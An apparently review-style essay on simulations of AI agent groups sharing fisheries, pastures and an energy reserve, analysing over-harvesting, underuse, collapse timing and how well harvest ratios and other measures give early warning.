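In each monthly round of GovSim, five agents fish in private, learn how much each caught, and talk. The remaining fish then double. *Kant-Q* (2026), which rebuilds the fishery for agents trained by reinforcement learning, reports that if the agents ask for more than the lake holds, the simulation hands out the fish one ton at a time, in random order, until none are left. Piatti and colleagues also wrote two other versions of GovSim with the same arithmetic, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory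 owners pollute a river.

They score each group with six measures.

| Measure | Definition | When an observer knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Months the stock lasts, up to 12 | When the run ends |
| Survival rate | Share of runs that last 12 months | After many runs |
| Total gain | Tons an agent catches over the run | Running total every month |
| Efficiency | The group's total catch divided by 600 tons (12 months at 50 tons), up to 100% | When the run ends |
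| Equality | 100% when all agents catch the same amount | Running score every month |
| Over-usage | Share of individual catches above the sustainable limit | Running score every month |

Over-usage is the only one of the three running scores that compares the harvest with what the lake can replace. Total gain rises fastest when a group is emptying the lake, and the equality score can be perfect at the same time. When Curvo and colleagues repeated the experiment, five copies of GPT-4o-mini each took 20 tons in the first month, which left no fish but gave them an equality score of 100 percent.

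The published formula for over-usage also doesn't match some reported scores. Piatti and colleagues' formula compares each agent's catch with the sustainable harvest for the whole group, which is 50 tons when the lake is full. The 20-ton catches would score zero by that formula, but Curvo and colleagues report 100 percent, so they must have used each agent's equal share of 10 tons instead.

Even then, the measure doesn't reflect the size of the excess. If all five agents take 11 tons, over-usage is 100 percent and the harvest ratio is 1.10. If one agent takes 20 tons and the others take 10 each, over-usage is 20 percent, but the ratio is 1.20. In *Kant-Q*, one group of trained agents kept the fish stock from collapsing for all 12 months with over-usage of 16 percent, presumably because some took less than their share while others took more. The harvest ratio is a better warning sign for the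 group as a whole, and individual catches then show which agents are responsible.

### The 2024 results

Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models, with five runs in each of the three versions. GPT-4o did best, lasting 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus lasted that long in 7 runs, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. The other eight models in the main results never lasted 12 months, and most of them used up the resource in the first month.

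These models are now old, but the reasons they failed still matter for detection. When the researchers asked each model to choose a harvest by itself, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 percent of the time. Scores on this test explained 92 percent of the variation in survival time between models. Groups survived four months longer on average when the researchers added one sentence to the agents' memory stating the current sustainable limit and warning what would happen if everyone exceeded it. Many groups apparently overfished because they had not worked out the limit.

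Arithmetic alone does not explain why models fail at the fishing task. Curvo and colleagues rewrote the fishery as a shared house where trash doubles and the agents have to remove it. They describe the two tasks as mathematically equivalent, yet most of the models that failed with fish succeeded with trash.

Conversation also reduced overuse. Among the models that had survived at least some runs, overuse rose by 22 percent when Piatti and colleagues stopped the agents from talking. The conversations were less useful for identifying an over-harvester, because an agent that had caught more than the others usually avoided the subject.

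### The first harvest as a forecast

Curvo and colleagues tested twelve models in the fishery, usually with three runs each. The fishery survived every run with GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3, but collapsed within about two months with the other nine models. Collapse typically followed a first harvest of more than 70 percent of the stock, while groups that took less than 50 percent survived to month 12. Taking exactly 50 percent must also be safe, because GPT-4-turbo's agents caught 120 tons each without ever exceeding their share, which is possible only if each caught 10 tons every month.

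The 50 percent limit follows from the doubling of the fish. If the fish multiply by g each month, a full lake refills only when the group leaves at least 1/g of the stock, so the largest sustainable first harvest is

1 − 1/g

of the stock. That is 50 percent when the fish double, 44 percent when they multiply by 1.8 and 67 percent when they triple.

The 70 percent figure also makes sense if groups keep asking for the same tonnage. After a group takes H tons from a full lake, the lake holds 2(100 − H) tons the next month. If H is at least 66.7, asking for H tons again empties it. A group that took 70 percent of whatever remained each month would last six months.

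This rule sorts the groups well but gives little warning. When a group takes everything in the first month, the same harvest triggers the alarm and causes the collapse, so the lead time is zero. When the lake lasts until the second month, the lead time is one month. An observer who could read the requests before the simulation carried them out would still have a chance to block them. The evidence is also weaker than it might appear from the number of runs, because runs of the same model tend to be alike and the researchers found both cut-offs in the same runs they were describing.

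Cases between 50 and 70 percent are uncertain, and some of the study's mixed groups probably began in that range. The first harvests in the table are calculated as if each GPT-4o-mini agent took 20 tons and every other agent took 10, as they did when all five agents used the same model.

| Group | Expected first harvest | Survival rate | Average survival time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 60 tons | 100% | 12.0 months |
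| 4 GPT-4-turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 60 tons | 0% | 3.7 months |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 70 tons | 33% | 6.3 months |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 80 tons | 0% | 1.0 month |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 90 tons | 0% | 1.3 months |

The first two groups probably started with the same harvest, but one always survived and the other never did, so the difference must lie in their later harvests. After a first harvest of 60 tons, the lake holds 80 tons in the second month and can replace a catch of at most 40. If each of the five agents then takes 10 tons a month, the stock falls to 60 tons, then to 20, and the group empties the lake in the fourth month, which is close to the average for the group with GPT-4-turbo.

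One of the DeepSeek-V3 groups made the same mistake at first. In a conversation that Curvo and colleagues reproduce, its agents agreed to catch 10 tons each because that would leave 50 tons to double, which is true only when the lake is full. They caught 46 tons the next month, a harvest ratio of 1.15. Such groups seem to have survived because their agents later cut their catches further when the stock required it.

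An alarm after the 60-ton harvest would have correctly signaled depletion, since the stock fell to 80 tons and then 68, but it would have been a false warning of collapse. To tell the two groups apart, an observer would have to recalculate the limit every month and check whether the catch fell with it.

### Why agents ask for half the pool

Large first requests become more dangerous as a group grows. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran GovSim with copies of Qwen3.5-35B that could not talk to one another and compared seven ways of prompting them to reason. They increased the group from 5 agents to 100 but kept the pool at 100 units. The sustainable harvest stayed at 50 units, so each agent's share fell from 10 units to half a unit. Requests had to be whole numbers, so 100 agents could sustain the pool only if at least half of them took nothing.

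The researchers recorded what each agent requested in the first round of the pasture version, when the pool was full. Under each of the six existing methods, some agents asked for half the pool or more at every group size. In the seventh method, which the researchers designed, each agent works out a division of the resource from the shared situation and takes the part assigned to its label, such as A0 or A1. The last column gives the average share of the 12 rounds that the resource lasted, across all three versions of the game with five agents.

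| Method | How the agent decides | Agents asking for half the pool or more, in groups of 100 | Rounds survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Picks the most useful action | Over 20% | 26.5% |
| Focal | Picks the option that stands out | Over 20% | 20.2% |
| Classic Theory of Mind | Predicts the others' actions and responds | Over 20% | 32.2% |
| ProAgent | Infers the others' intentions | Over 20% | 16.4% |
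| HypMinds | Tests hypotheses about the others' strategies | Fewer | 46.5% |
| CFD | Rejects choices based on an arbitrary convention | Fewer | 59.2% |
| Theory of Scene | Divides the resource by label | Almost none | 85.2% |

ReAct and Focal agents planned as if they were alone. They calculated how much a single harvester could take and still let the pool refill, which is half the pool, but did not divide that amount by the number of agents, so their requests stayed at 50 units regardless of group size. Agents using Classic Theory of Mind and ProAgent made a different mistake by expecting the others to graze heavily and trying to harvest first.

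Two requests for 50 units are enough to empty the pool. If 20 of the 100 agents each request 50 units, they request 1,000 in total, and the harvest ratio is at least 20. This signal is very strong, but it appears in the same round as the collapse.

An agent can make either mistake without being selfish. Yuan and colleagues told each agent to maximize its own long-run harvest, so their experiment does not show how agents with other goals would behave. But an agent that cared only about protecting the pasture could also forget to divide by the number of agents, and its written reasoning would be about leaving enough grass to regrow. Similarly, an agent content with a small, steady harvest may take more now if it distrusts the others and expects the pool to be gone next round. Searching the agents' reasoning for greed could miss both mistakes, but the size of their requests would reveal them.

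HypMinds agents may have held back partly by accident. In groups of 100, the software lost 48 percent of their decisions because the answers were too long or unreadable, and those agents made a default move instead.

Across the seven methods, fewer large requests in the first round correlated with longer survival. A good first round is weaker evidence that any one group will survive, because in runs of 120 rounds even Theory of Scene agents sometimes took almost everything in a single later round.

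### Newer models and changing limits

More recent models still overfish in some conditions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where each agent needs 7 units of fish a round. An agent that falls short and has no savings leaves the game permanently. Five agents need 35 units a round, well below the 50 that a full lake can replace. Yet only 72.5 percent of the 40 runs lasted all 12 rounds with at least one agent left, and 52.5 percent did so without any agent starving.

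In another condition, the agents could write rules as computer programs and vote on them. The share of runs without starvation rose to 75 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons.

The agents did much worse when the lake's capacity gradually shrank from 100 units to 65. Without laws, only 5 percent of runs avoided starvation, even though a group that saved fish early on could have fed everyone. A need for 35 units is 70 percent of the sustainable harvest from a full lake when capacity is 100 units, 108 percent when it is 65, and 125 percent when it is 56, the level it fell to in a third condition. An alarm fixed at 50 units would not detect this change.

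A fixed reference can mislead an observer even if the capacity never changes. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that must discover the consequences of their harvests in a fishery with logistic growth. They divide each round's harvest by the largest harvest the fishery can sustain at its most productive stock level, and treat a result above 1 as over-harvesting. An observer can calculate this ratio during play, but its denominator does not fall with the stock. In the GovSim lake, the equivalent denominator is always 50 tons, so a catch of 40 tons from a stock of 60 scores 0.80, although it is 1.33 times what the stock can replace.

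Newer models also differ in how much the wording of their instructions affects them. When Shen and colleagues told five agents that they were all on good terms, groups of GPT-4.1 scored about the same as they did without that statement. Groups of GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen-3-32B did better in some versions and worse in others.

The first harvest has to be interpreted differently in other recent simulations. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) begins with a round in which the agents can only talk, so their first harvest may already reflect an agreement. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the formal right to take everything left in the pool. A modest first harvest is less reassuring in that simulation because that agent can still empty the pool.

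### When groups take too little

A group can also survive by leaving much of the resource unused. In the runs by Curvo and colleagues, GPT-4o agents lasted all 12 months but caught only 71 of a possible 120 tons each. An alarm that responds only to a harvest ratio above 1 would not detect this underuse.

Underuse can persist even when agents know that more is available. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one computing job each and a choice of two servers. Server B could process two jobs a round. Server A could process six after recovering from a failure, but the shared status report was two rounds out of date and still listed its capacity as zero. Unlike fish, server capacity left unused in one round does not carry over to the next.

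The agents first had to discover the recovery. In one test, two models started from a history in which no one had succeeded at server A. Given either the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules, they never tried it in 1,152 decisions. When the researchers added a short description of how the server might recover and a more detailed status report, 58 percent of GPT-6 Luna agents and 99 percent of Claude Haiku 5.5 agents tried server A.

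In a later test, Ezaki and colleagues showed the nine remaining agents a record of a job that had succeeded at server A. The two servers could have completed eight of the nine jobs, but groups completed an average of between 4.9 and 6.0, depending on which of five models they used. Four of the models sent nearly every job to server A, and the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many to server B.

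Like the agents on the shared pasture, these agents tended to make the same choice because they were copies of one model with the same information and no way to talk. Giving each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised the average to about 7.4 jobs for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini. Almost all Luna and Haiku agents still chose server A.

Adding up requests across servers can hide this problem. Nine requests for eight places give a ratio of 1.13, which looks like slight overuse, but the ratio is 1.5 at server A and zero at server B. An observer of several lakes would likewise need a ratio for each one.

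Extra capacity can go unnoticed in a fishery too. Suppose the GovSim lake's capacity rises from 100 tons to 140. If a group keeps taking 50 tons, the remaining 50 double to 100, so the stock never grows and the harvest record doesn't reveal the extra capacity. If the group takes 45 tons, the stock rises to 110, then 130, then 140. The sustainable harvest is now 70 tons, so a catch of 60 would be safe, but an observer still using the old limit of 50 would calculate a ratio of 1.20 and raise a false alarm.

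A detector therefore needs a lower reference point as well as an upper one, and both have to change with the lake. The upper limit is half the stock. The lower limit is the stock minus half the capacity, because if the group leaves more than half the capacity in the water, the fish no longer have room to double. For a capacity of 100 tons, the limits are:

| Stock (tons) | Smallest harvest that wastes no regrowth | Largest sustainable harvest |
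|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 | 40 | 45 |
| 80 | 30 | 40 |
| 70 | 20 | 35 |
| 60 | 10 | 30 |
| 50 | 0 | 25 |

A low harvest ratio can be good or bad, depending on how much fish the lake holds. At 80 tons, a ratio of 0.75 means a catch of 30 tons, which lets the lake refill in one month. At 100 tons, the same ratio means a catch of 37.5 tons, and the group gives up 12.5 tons that the lake would have replaced.

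Harvests below the lower limit can also be a sign of a fault in the agents. If the software cannot read an agent's answer and records a catch of zero, a detector with only an upper limit would classify the failure as restraint.

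## A simulated energy reserve where excess requests came before depletion

Many of the groups that failed in GovSim emptied their lake within a month or two, so an observer had almost no time to act on a warning. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied a shared energy reserve that drains more slowly. Even in the harshest of the four main conditions, the reserve lasted an average of 14 to 20 rounds, depending on the model. Well before it ran out, the agents were asking for more than it could replace, although much of that excess followed from the experiment's design.

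### Day and night at the reserve

Each group consists of four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3, each playing a household. The reserve can hold 60 kWh and starts at 30. It regrows every day by the logistic rule, which gives it a maximum sustainable yield, as in a fishery, though real batteries do not behave like this.

By day, each household has 7.25 kWh of surplus electricity. It can store this in its own battery, which starts with 2.5 kWh, or contribute it to the reserve, losing 5 percent in the transfer. At night the household needs 10 kWh, but it can switch off up to 3 kWh of that (curtailment). Its battery covers as much of the rest as possible, and the household can request the remainder from the reserve. If the requests exceed what the reserve holds, the simulation cuts them all by the same proportion, and the households buy the missing electricity from the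 grid at a high price. Heavy use also gradually reduces the reserve's capacity.

The prompt gives each agent the goal of keeping its own electricity on throughout the run, with little curtailment and few grid purchases. It includes a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily reduces future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to preserve the reserve. Agents see the reserve level and the expected regrowth. They cannot communicate or see each other's actions, and they do not know that the run lasts 24 rounds.

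A household that stores its whole surplus is still 2.75 kWh short each night, so the four households are 11 kWh short. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues kept this demand constant and varied only the reserve's regrowth rate, so that demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times peak regrowth. At 1.2, the reserve can replace at most 9.17 kWh a day.

### The reserve gap

To measure depletion, the researchers compared the reserve at the end of each night, S, with its most productive level, M, which is half its current capacity:

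reserve gap = average over all rounds of max(0, M − S) / M

The gap is 0.5 both for a reserve that ends every night at half of M and for one that stays at M for 12 rounds and is empty for the other 12. It stays at zero until the reserve drops below M, so it shows depletion only after it has begun.

With demand at 0.8 times peak regrowth, no model produced a gap. At 1.0 times, only Gemini did, and its gap was just 0.005. The table shows results for higher demand, averaged over ten runs for each model and condition.

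| Model | Gap at 1.1 | Gap at 1.2 | Requests in rounds 1–12 at 1.2, relative to peak regrowth | Round in which the reserve ran out at 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.132 | 0.394 | 1.04 | 19.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.241 | 0.455 | 1.48 | 17.0 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 1.11 | 14.3 |

At 1.2, the average reserve fell below its most productive level between rounds 5 and 7, and 29 of the 30 runs ended with it almost empty. Households made between 93 and 99 percent of their grid purchases in the second half of the run, so their own electricity supply gave little early warning. More reasoning helped only Gemini, whose gap at 1.2 fell from 0.455 to 0.102.

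### How early the requests gave warning

Across the three models, requests in rounds 1 to 12 averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth. An observer who waited for this 12-round average would raise the alarm five to seven rounds after the reserve fell below its most productive level, and only two to eight rounds before it ran out.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues do not report requests round by round, but their equations let us reconstruct a likely sequence for Grok. If every household stores its whole surplus, curtails nothing and requests everything it still lacks, the reserve at 1.2 changes as follows.

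| Round | Total request (kWh) | Harvest ratio | Reserve at end of round (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 38.2 |
| 2 | 11.0 | 1.30 | 35.7 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 1.25 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 1.22 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 11.0 | 1.21 | 29.6 |
| 10 | 11.0 | 1.32 | 18.6 |
| 13 | 11.0 | 1.95 | 6.0 |
| 14 | 11.0 | 3.32 | 0 |

The first request is small because the batteries start with some charge. Over 12 rounds, requests under this rule average 1.11 times peak regrowth, the same as Grok's. The reserve runs out in round 14, close to Grok's average of 14.3, so Grok's agents probably behaved in much the same way.

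If so, an observer could have raised the alarm in round 2, three rounds before the reserve fell below its most productive level and 12 before it ran out. But the reserve also started to fall in round 2, and by the end of round 3 it was more than 10 percent below its peak. Watching requests would therefore have given only one more round of warning than waiting for a 10 percent fall.

The harvest ratio also falls slightly between rounds 2 and 5 because the shrinking reserve is approaching the level at which it regrows fastest. An observer could mistake this for growing restraint, but the households request the same amount every night.

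The choice of denominator also affects false alarms. When demand equals peak regrowth, the same rule gives a harvest ratio of 1.13 in round 2, although the reserve stays above its most productive level for all 24 rounds. Dividing requests by peak regrowth, as the study does, gives 1.00 and no alarm. However, the reserve's capacity falls by about 1.5 kWh over the run, which agrees with the losses reported for GPT and Grok, and in a longer run the reserve would drop below its most productive level in about round 26.

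Gemini's requests are harder to interpret. They averaged about 13.6 kWh a round, which is more than the total shortfall four households would have if they stored all their surplus. The agents probably put some surplus into the reserve and then asked for it back. This would explain why Gemini requested the most but emptied the reserve later than Grok. An observer should therefore subtract contributions from requests before comparing the result with regrowth.

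### How much of the warning was built in

Trouble at 1.2 was predictable from the demand and the regrowth rate before the first round. Private storage cannot reduce the nightly shortfall below 11 kWh once the initial charge is gone. To bring requests down to 9.17 kWh, the households together have to curtail at least 1.83 kWh or buy that much from the grid. The excess in round 2 therefore shows mainly that they did not curtail or buy enough.

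That is still informative, because the four households could easily have used less. They could switch off up to 12 kWh a night, and sustaining the reserve would have required less than a fifth of that, even allowing for wear. An observer could learn more by tracking curtailment directly. If curtailment is near zero while demand exceeds peak regrowth, the agents are relying on the reserve to make up for a shortage it cannot cover for long.

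Grok's agents do seem to have cut their use, but too late. After the reserve ran out, the four households were short about 107 kWh over the rest of an average run. They bought only 28 kWh from the grid in the whole run, so they must have covered most of the difference by switching off load. This part of their policy was not visible while the reserve was healthy.

### A planner and four self-interested households

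The researchers calculated two benchmarks to find out whether the depletion was avoidable. In one, a planner chooses a single policy for all four households to give the group the best service over time. In the other, called open access, each household serves only itself, and the researchers looked for a combination of policies in which no household could do much better by changing only its own. Both benchmarks assign a penalty of 1 to each kilowatt-hour bought from the grid and 0.5 to each one curtailed.

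At a discount factor of 0.95, both benchmarks sustain the reserve in all four main conditions. The planner at 1.2 does so because restraint leads to a much smaller discounted loss. Once wear is included, sustaining the reserve takes about 2.1 kWh of curtailment a round, and the group loses about 1 each round as a result. If nobody ever curtails, the group loses nothing until round 14 and then about 11 every round. A loss 13 rounds away still counts for 51 percent of its full value.

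Self-interest can also be enough to make a household curtail its share. If three households curtail and the fourth does not, the fourth saves about 0.26 a round. The reserve then lasts about 38 rounds, after which the fourth household pays 2.75 a round for grid electricity. At a discount factor of 0.95, that later cost is equivalent to about 0.39 a round from the start, which is more than the 0.26 saved, so the household loses by cheating. At a discount factor of 0.90, the later cost is equivalent to only 0.05 a round, so the household gains by cheating.

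However, the benchmarks assume that each household always curtails the same fraction of its flexible demand. A household that waited until the reserve was empty to curtail, as Grok's agents apparently did, would lose half as much. At 0.95, its later loss would be equivalent to about 0.20 a round, less than it saved by cheating. The finding that self-interested households sustain the reserve at 0.95 may therefore depend on this restriction.

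### Were the agents impatient?

The researchers then lowered the discount factor in the open-access benchmark until its reserve gaps resembled those of the models. They also ran a fast-renewal test that raised both regrowth and demand but kept demand at 1.2 times peak regrowth.

| Discount factor | Open-access gap at 1.1 | Open-access gap at 1.2 | Open-access gap at 1.2, fast renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
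| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 | 0.045 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 | 0.003 |
| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both main scarcity conditions, Grok's gap is close to the benchmark at 0.90, Gemini's lies between those at 0.90 and 0.91, and GPT's between those at 0.91 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the groups behave like "impatient optimisers". The phrase describes the path of the reserve, and they do not claim to have measured a discount factor inside any model. They note that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could produce the same path.

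The fast-renewal test is another reason to be cautious about explaining the gaps as impatience. The models' gaps there were between 0.630 and 0.717, far above the benchmark's 0.193 at 0.90. Impatience could explain them only if the same models became much less patient when the reserve regrew faster. The rule of storing everything, curtailing nothing and requesting the rest needs no such assumption. It involves no calculation about the future, yet it comes within 0.01 of Grok's gap in all three scarcity conditions.

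A patient agent might also over-harvest because it expects the others to. If nobody else curtails, a household at 1.2 would have to sustain the reserve alone and would lose about 1.05 a round. If it let the reserve run out and curtailed afterwards, it would lose about 1.38 a round from round 14, equivalent to only 0.71 a round from the start at a discount factor of 0.95. It would therefore drain the reserve, even though it would be patient enough to sustain it if the others helped.

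The estimate of patience also depends on the reward the researchers assumed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that many estimates of a reward similarly depend on the assumed discount factor.

Asking a model about its time preferences does not settle the matter either. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave several models a standard questionnaire about choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. The models discounted the future several times less steeply than people do. But when a small Qwen model had to write out its reasoning, it preferred $31 today to a guaranteed $620 in a week. In another test, 30 models had to choose an investment that would pay out before a deadline. GPT-5.4 Mini was among the few that chose correctly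 at least 95 percent of the time, yet groups of the same model drained the energy reserve.

The energy study's main measures don't describe individual agents. A total request of 11 kWh could come from four households asking for equal amounts, or from one that curtails and another that asks for more. In an experiment with people, Somasse, Smith and Chapman (2018), in *Characterizing Actions in a Dynamic Common Pool Resource Game*, classified each participant's withdrawals as irresponsible, sustainable or constructive, and measured how strongly each action fitted its category. Doing the same for the energy reserve would require data on each household's requests, contributions and curtailment in every round.

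## Long runs and stress tests of agents that look sustainable

The households drawing on the energy reserve probably requested too much for many rounds before it ran out. Other groups harvest sustainably for many rounds and then take almost everything at once, so an observer would see nothing wrong in their earlier harvests.

### Collapse in a single round

Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim for up to 120 rounds instead of the usual 12. Their agents used the Theory of Scene prompt, which had done best in the standard runs. Half of the runs had ended by round 12 in the pasture version and by round 28 in the pollution version.

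In ordinary rounds, the agents took almost exactly half of the pool, and the rest grew back to the previous level. Then, in a single round, they took nearly all of it. The agents' written reasoning shows that they normally divided half of the pool by the number of agents, but in that round they divided the whole pool. With 100 units and five agents, that mistake raises each request from 10 units to 20. The harvest ratio jumps from 1.00 to 2.00 in the same round as the collapse, so the lead time is zero. The stock is steady until then, so its variance and autocorrelation give no warning either.

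Policies A and B, described earlier, also had identical records before a collapse, but they differed at stock levels not yet observed. The Theory of Scene agents, however, had already harvested safely at much the same stock level, round after round. Testing every stock level once would not be enough, because the same agents can respond differently the next time.

Researchers may be able to find such a mistake sooner by making it more common. Theory of Scene normally has each agent consider whether the group is competing for the same resource. When Yuan and colleagues removed that step, the agents divided the pool's full capacity, and the resource lasted an average of 58.1 percent of the 12 rounds, down from 85.2 percent. A weakened prompt can show what kind of mistake to look for, but not how often agents make it under the original prompt.

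### Emptying the pool in the last round

Emptying the pool at the end of a run may be optimal play. In the fishery version, the Theory of Scene groups kept the lake at capacity until the final rounds and then emptied it. This was optimal because the agents knew how long the game would last, and leftover fish were worth nothing to them. Groups using two other methods, CFD and HypMinds, depleted their lakes earlier, while the fish were still worth preserving.

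A group that takes 50 tons in each of the first 119 rounds and 100 in the last catches 6,050 tons, while one that empties the lake in round 60 catches only 3,050. For the group, even round 119 is too early to empty the lake, because taking 50 tons and then 100 is better than taking 100 and then nothing. A self-interested agent may still start overfishing early, since the others share the loss of regrowth.

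An observer can test for this by changing the announced length of the game. If the final burst of harvesting moves with the announced last round, the agents are probably responding to the deadline. Hiding the last round removes the incentive for this burst, but then the test does not show what the agents would do if they knew when the game ended.

The agents in *Kant-Q* had no reason to empty the lake at the end, because their training treated GovSim's 12-month limit as a reset and taught them to value catches over an unlimited future, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the 12-month test, each of the five agents caught 120 tons and none over-used the lake. Each could have caught 130 tons if they had all taken 20 tons in the last month instead of 10. Their restraint in month 12 is therefore weak evidence of how agents trained to expect a final month would behave.

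### How many clean rounds are enough

Suppose a group has the same chance p of making a fatal mistake in every round. The chance that it lasts n rounds is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If half of the runs have ended by round 12, p is about 5.6 percent, compared with about 2.4 percent if half have ended by round 28.

| Risk per round | Chance of lasting 12 rounds | Chance of lasting 120 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6% (pasture) | 50% | 0.1% |
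| 2.4% (pollution) | 74% | 5% |
| 1% | 89% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 89% |

A policy that almost never lasts 120 rounds can therefore pass a 12-round test about three times out of four.

The calculation also works in reverse. After n rounds without a collapse, the highest risk per round that an observer cannot rule out at 95 percent confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

One 12-round run without a collapse is still consistent with a collapse risk of up to 22 percent per round. Five such runs, 60 rounds in all, lower that limit to 4.9 percent, but at that risk 45 percent of runs would still collapse within 12 rounds. Ruling out a risk of 1 percent per round takes about 300 rounds without a collapse.

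If the risk of collapse is the same in every round, ten runs of 12 rounds provide as much evidence as one run of 120. Short runs are less informative if the risk grows as the agents' history gets longer. Repeated runs also add little if they are nearly identical. Piatti and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word every time, so five of their 12-round runs may provide less evidence than 60 independent rounds would.

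The assumption of constant risk fits the standard 12-round runs fairly well. Under it, the resource would last an average of 74 percent of the 12 rounds in the pasture version and 88 percent in the pollution version. Yuan and colleagues measured 72.0 and 84.5 percent in 50 runs of each, and both differences are smaller than the standard error. If half of the pasture runs had collapsed in round 1 and the rest had survived, the average would have been 54 percent. The collapses therefore seem to have been spread over the run, though the risk may have risen or fallen somewhat.

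Independent mistakes are a less likely explanation. For five independent agents to all make the same mistake in 2.4 percent of rounds, each would have to make it in nearly half of all rounds. One or two agents would then often take 20 units while the others took 10, but the ordinary rounds were almost perfect. Because the agents are copies of one model with the same information, some situations may lead all of them to the same mistake. Researchers could test this by replaying the inputs from a fatal round many times and comparing the results with those from a safe round.

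The wording of the task also affects how long the resource lasts. In the fishery version, which has the same arithmetic as the other two, the resource lasted an average of 99.0 percent of the 12 rounds. Testing these agents only on the fishery version would have greatly overestimated their reliability on a pasture.

### A single harvester over 100 steps

A resource with only one user removes the problem of sharing. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, gave language models sole control of a potato field for 100 steps, with ten runs per model. The field regrows by the rule

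next stock = min(20, (stock − harvest + 1)^1.1)

The model sees its full history and receives two separate scores. One equals the harvest. The other is a penalty of half the instability, which is

instability = max(0, |harvest − average harvest so far| − 1)

From a full field of 20 potatoes, a model can take 5 each step indefinitely. If it takes 6 each step, the stock is still about 18.5 after three steps but falls below 6 by the tenth. If the model takes everything, one potato always regrows, despite the prompt's warning that nothing will. The field can then refill in seven more steps if the model leaves it alone. The task therefore tests whether a model manages the field well, but it cannot produce a permanent collapse.

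Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take more than was best for its long-term harvest, which slowed regrowth. It had no rivals, so competition cannot explain this. GPT-4o mini usually let the field fill up and then took too little, often in a repeating pattern. In one run it was cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 potatoes at step 34, when the field held about 12, and was still doing so at step 100, when the field was full. That averages 3 potatoes a step, well below the sustainable 5.

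The cycle was safe at those stock levels, but it did not change as the stock grew. If the field fell below about 10 potatoes, taking an average of 3 would shrink it further. The run does not show whether GPT-4o mini would have cut its harvest in time.

The instability measure was not designed to detect depletion and would do so poorly. If an agent starts with a full field and keeps taking 6 potatoes, the measure stays at zero until the field can no longer supply them. But it was slightly positive whenever GPT-4o mini took 4 during the harmless cycle near the end of its run.

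The late-run failures that *BioBlue* is better known for came from its other tasks. In one, a model had to keep two quantities near their targets. GPT-4o mini managed this for about 40 steps in one run, then kept adding to one quantity until it was more than 200 units too high. This failure is a good reason to run long tests, but not evidence that the model would suddenly over-harvest a renewable resource. Both models tested date from 2024, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose describe patterns of failure without reporting overall scores, so the results are a weak guide to how current models would behave.

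### A lake that shrinks

A longer run may still miss a problem if conditions never change. In Rehm's fishery, each agent needs 7 units a round. While the lake's capacity stayed at 100, no GPT-5.4 Mini agent starved in any of the five runs, all the agents caught equal amounts, and the total harvest never exceeded half the capacity. But when the capacity shrank to 65, every run ended in round 8, and when it shrank to 56, every run ended in round 7.

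At a capacity of 100, these agents caught an average of 35 units a round, exactly what the five of them needed. The table shows what happens if they keep asking for 35. It assumes the capacity stays at 100 for two rounds and then falls by up to 15 units a round.

| Round | Stock, capacity falling to 65 | Harvest ratio | Stock, capacity falling to 56 | Harvest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.70 | 100 | 0.70 |
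| 2 | 100 | 0.70 | 100 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 85 | 0.82 | 85 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 70 | 1.00 | 70 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 65 | 1.08 | 56 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 60 | 1.17 | 42 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 50 | 1.40 | 14, then empty | 5.00 |
| 8 | 30, then empty | 2.33 | | |

This simple rule empties the lake in the same rounds as GPT-5.4 Mini did, and its total catch is within about 6 units of the reported average in both conditions. The agents were therefore probably meeting a fixed need, which looked the same as deliberate conservation in the stable lake. The harvest ratio gives a warning in round 5, three rounds before one collapse and two before the other, but by then the stock has fallen by more than a third.

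The agents had a reason not to cut their catch, since any agent without savings would have starved if it did. At a capacity of 65, agents could have covered the shortfall with fish saved in the early rounds, so the test measures foresight as well as restraint.

The shrinking lake also changed which models looked safest. The table shows five of the eight models, without the option to pass laws.

| Model | Runs without starvation, capacity 100 | Runs without starvation, capacity falling to 65 | Average rounds, capacity falling to 65 |
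|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 0% | 8.0 |
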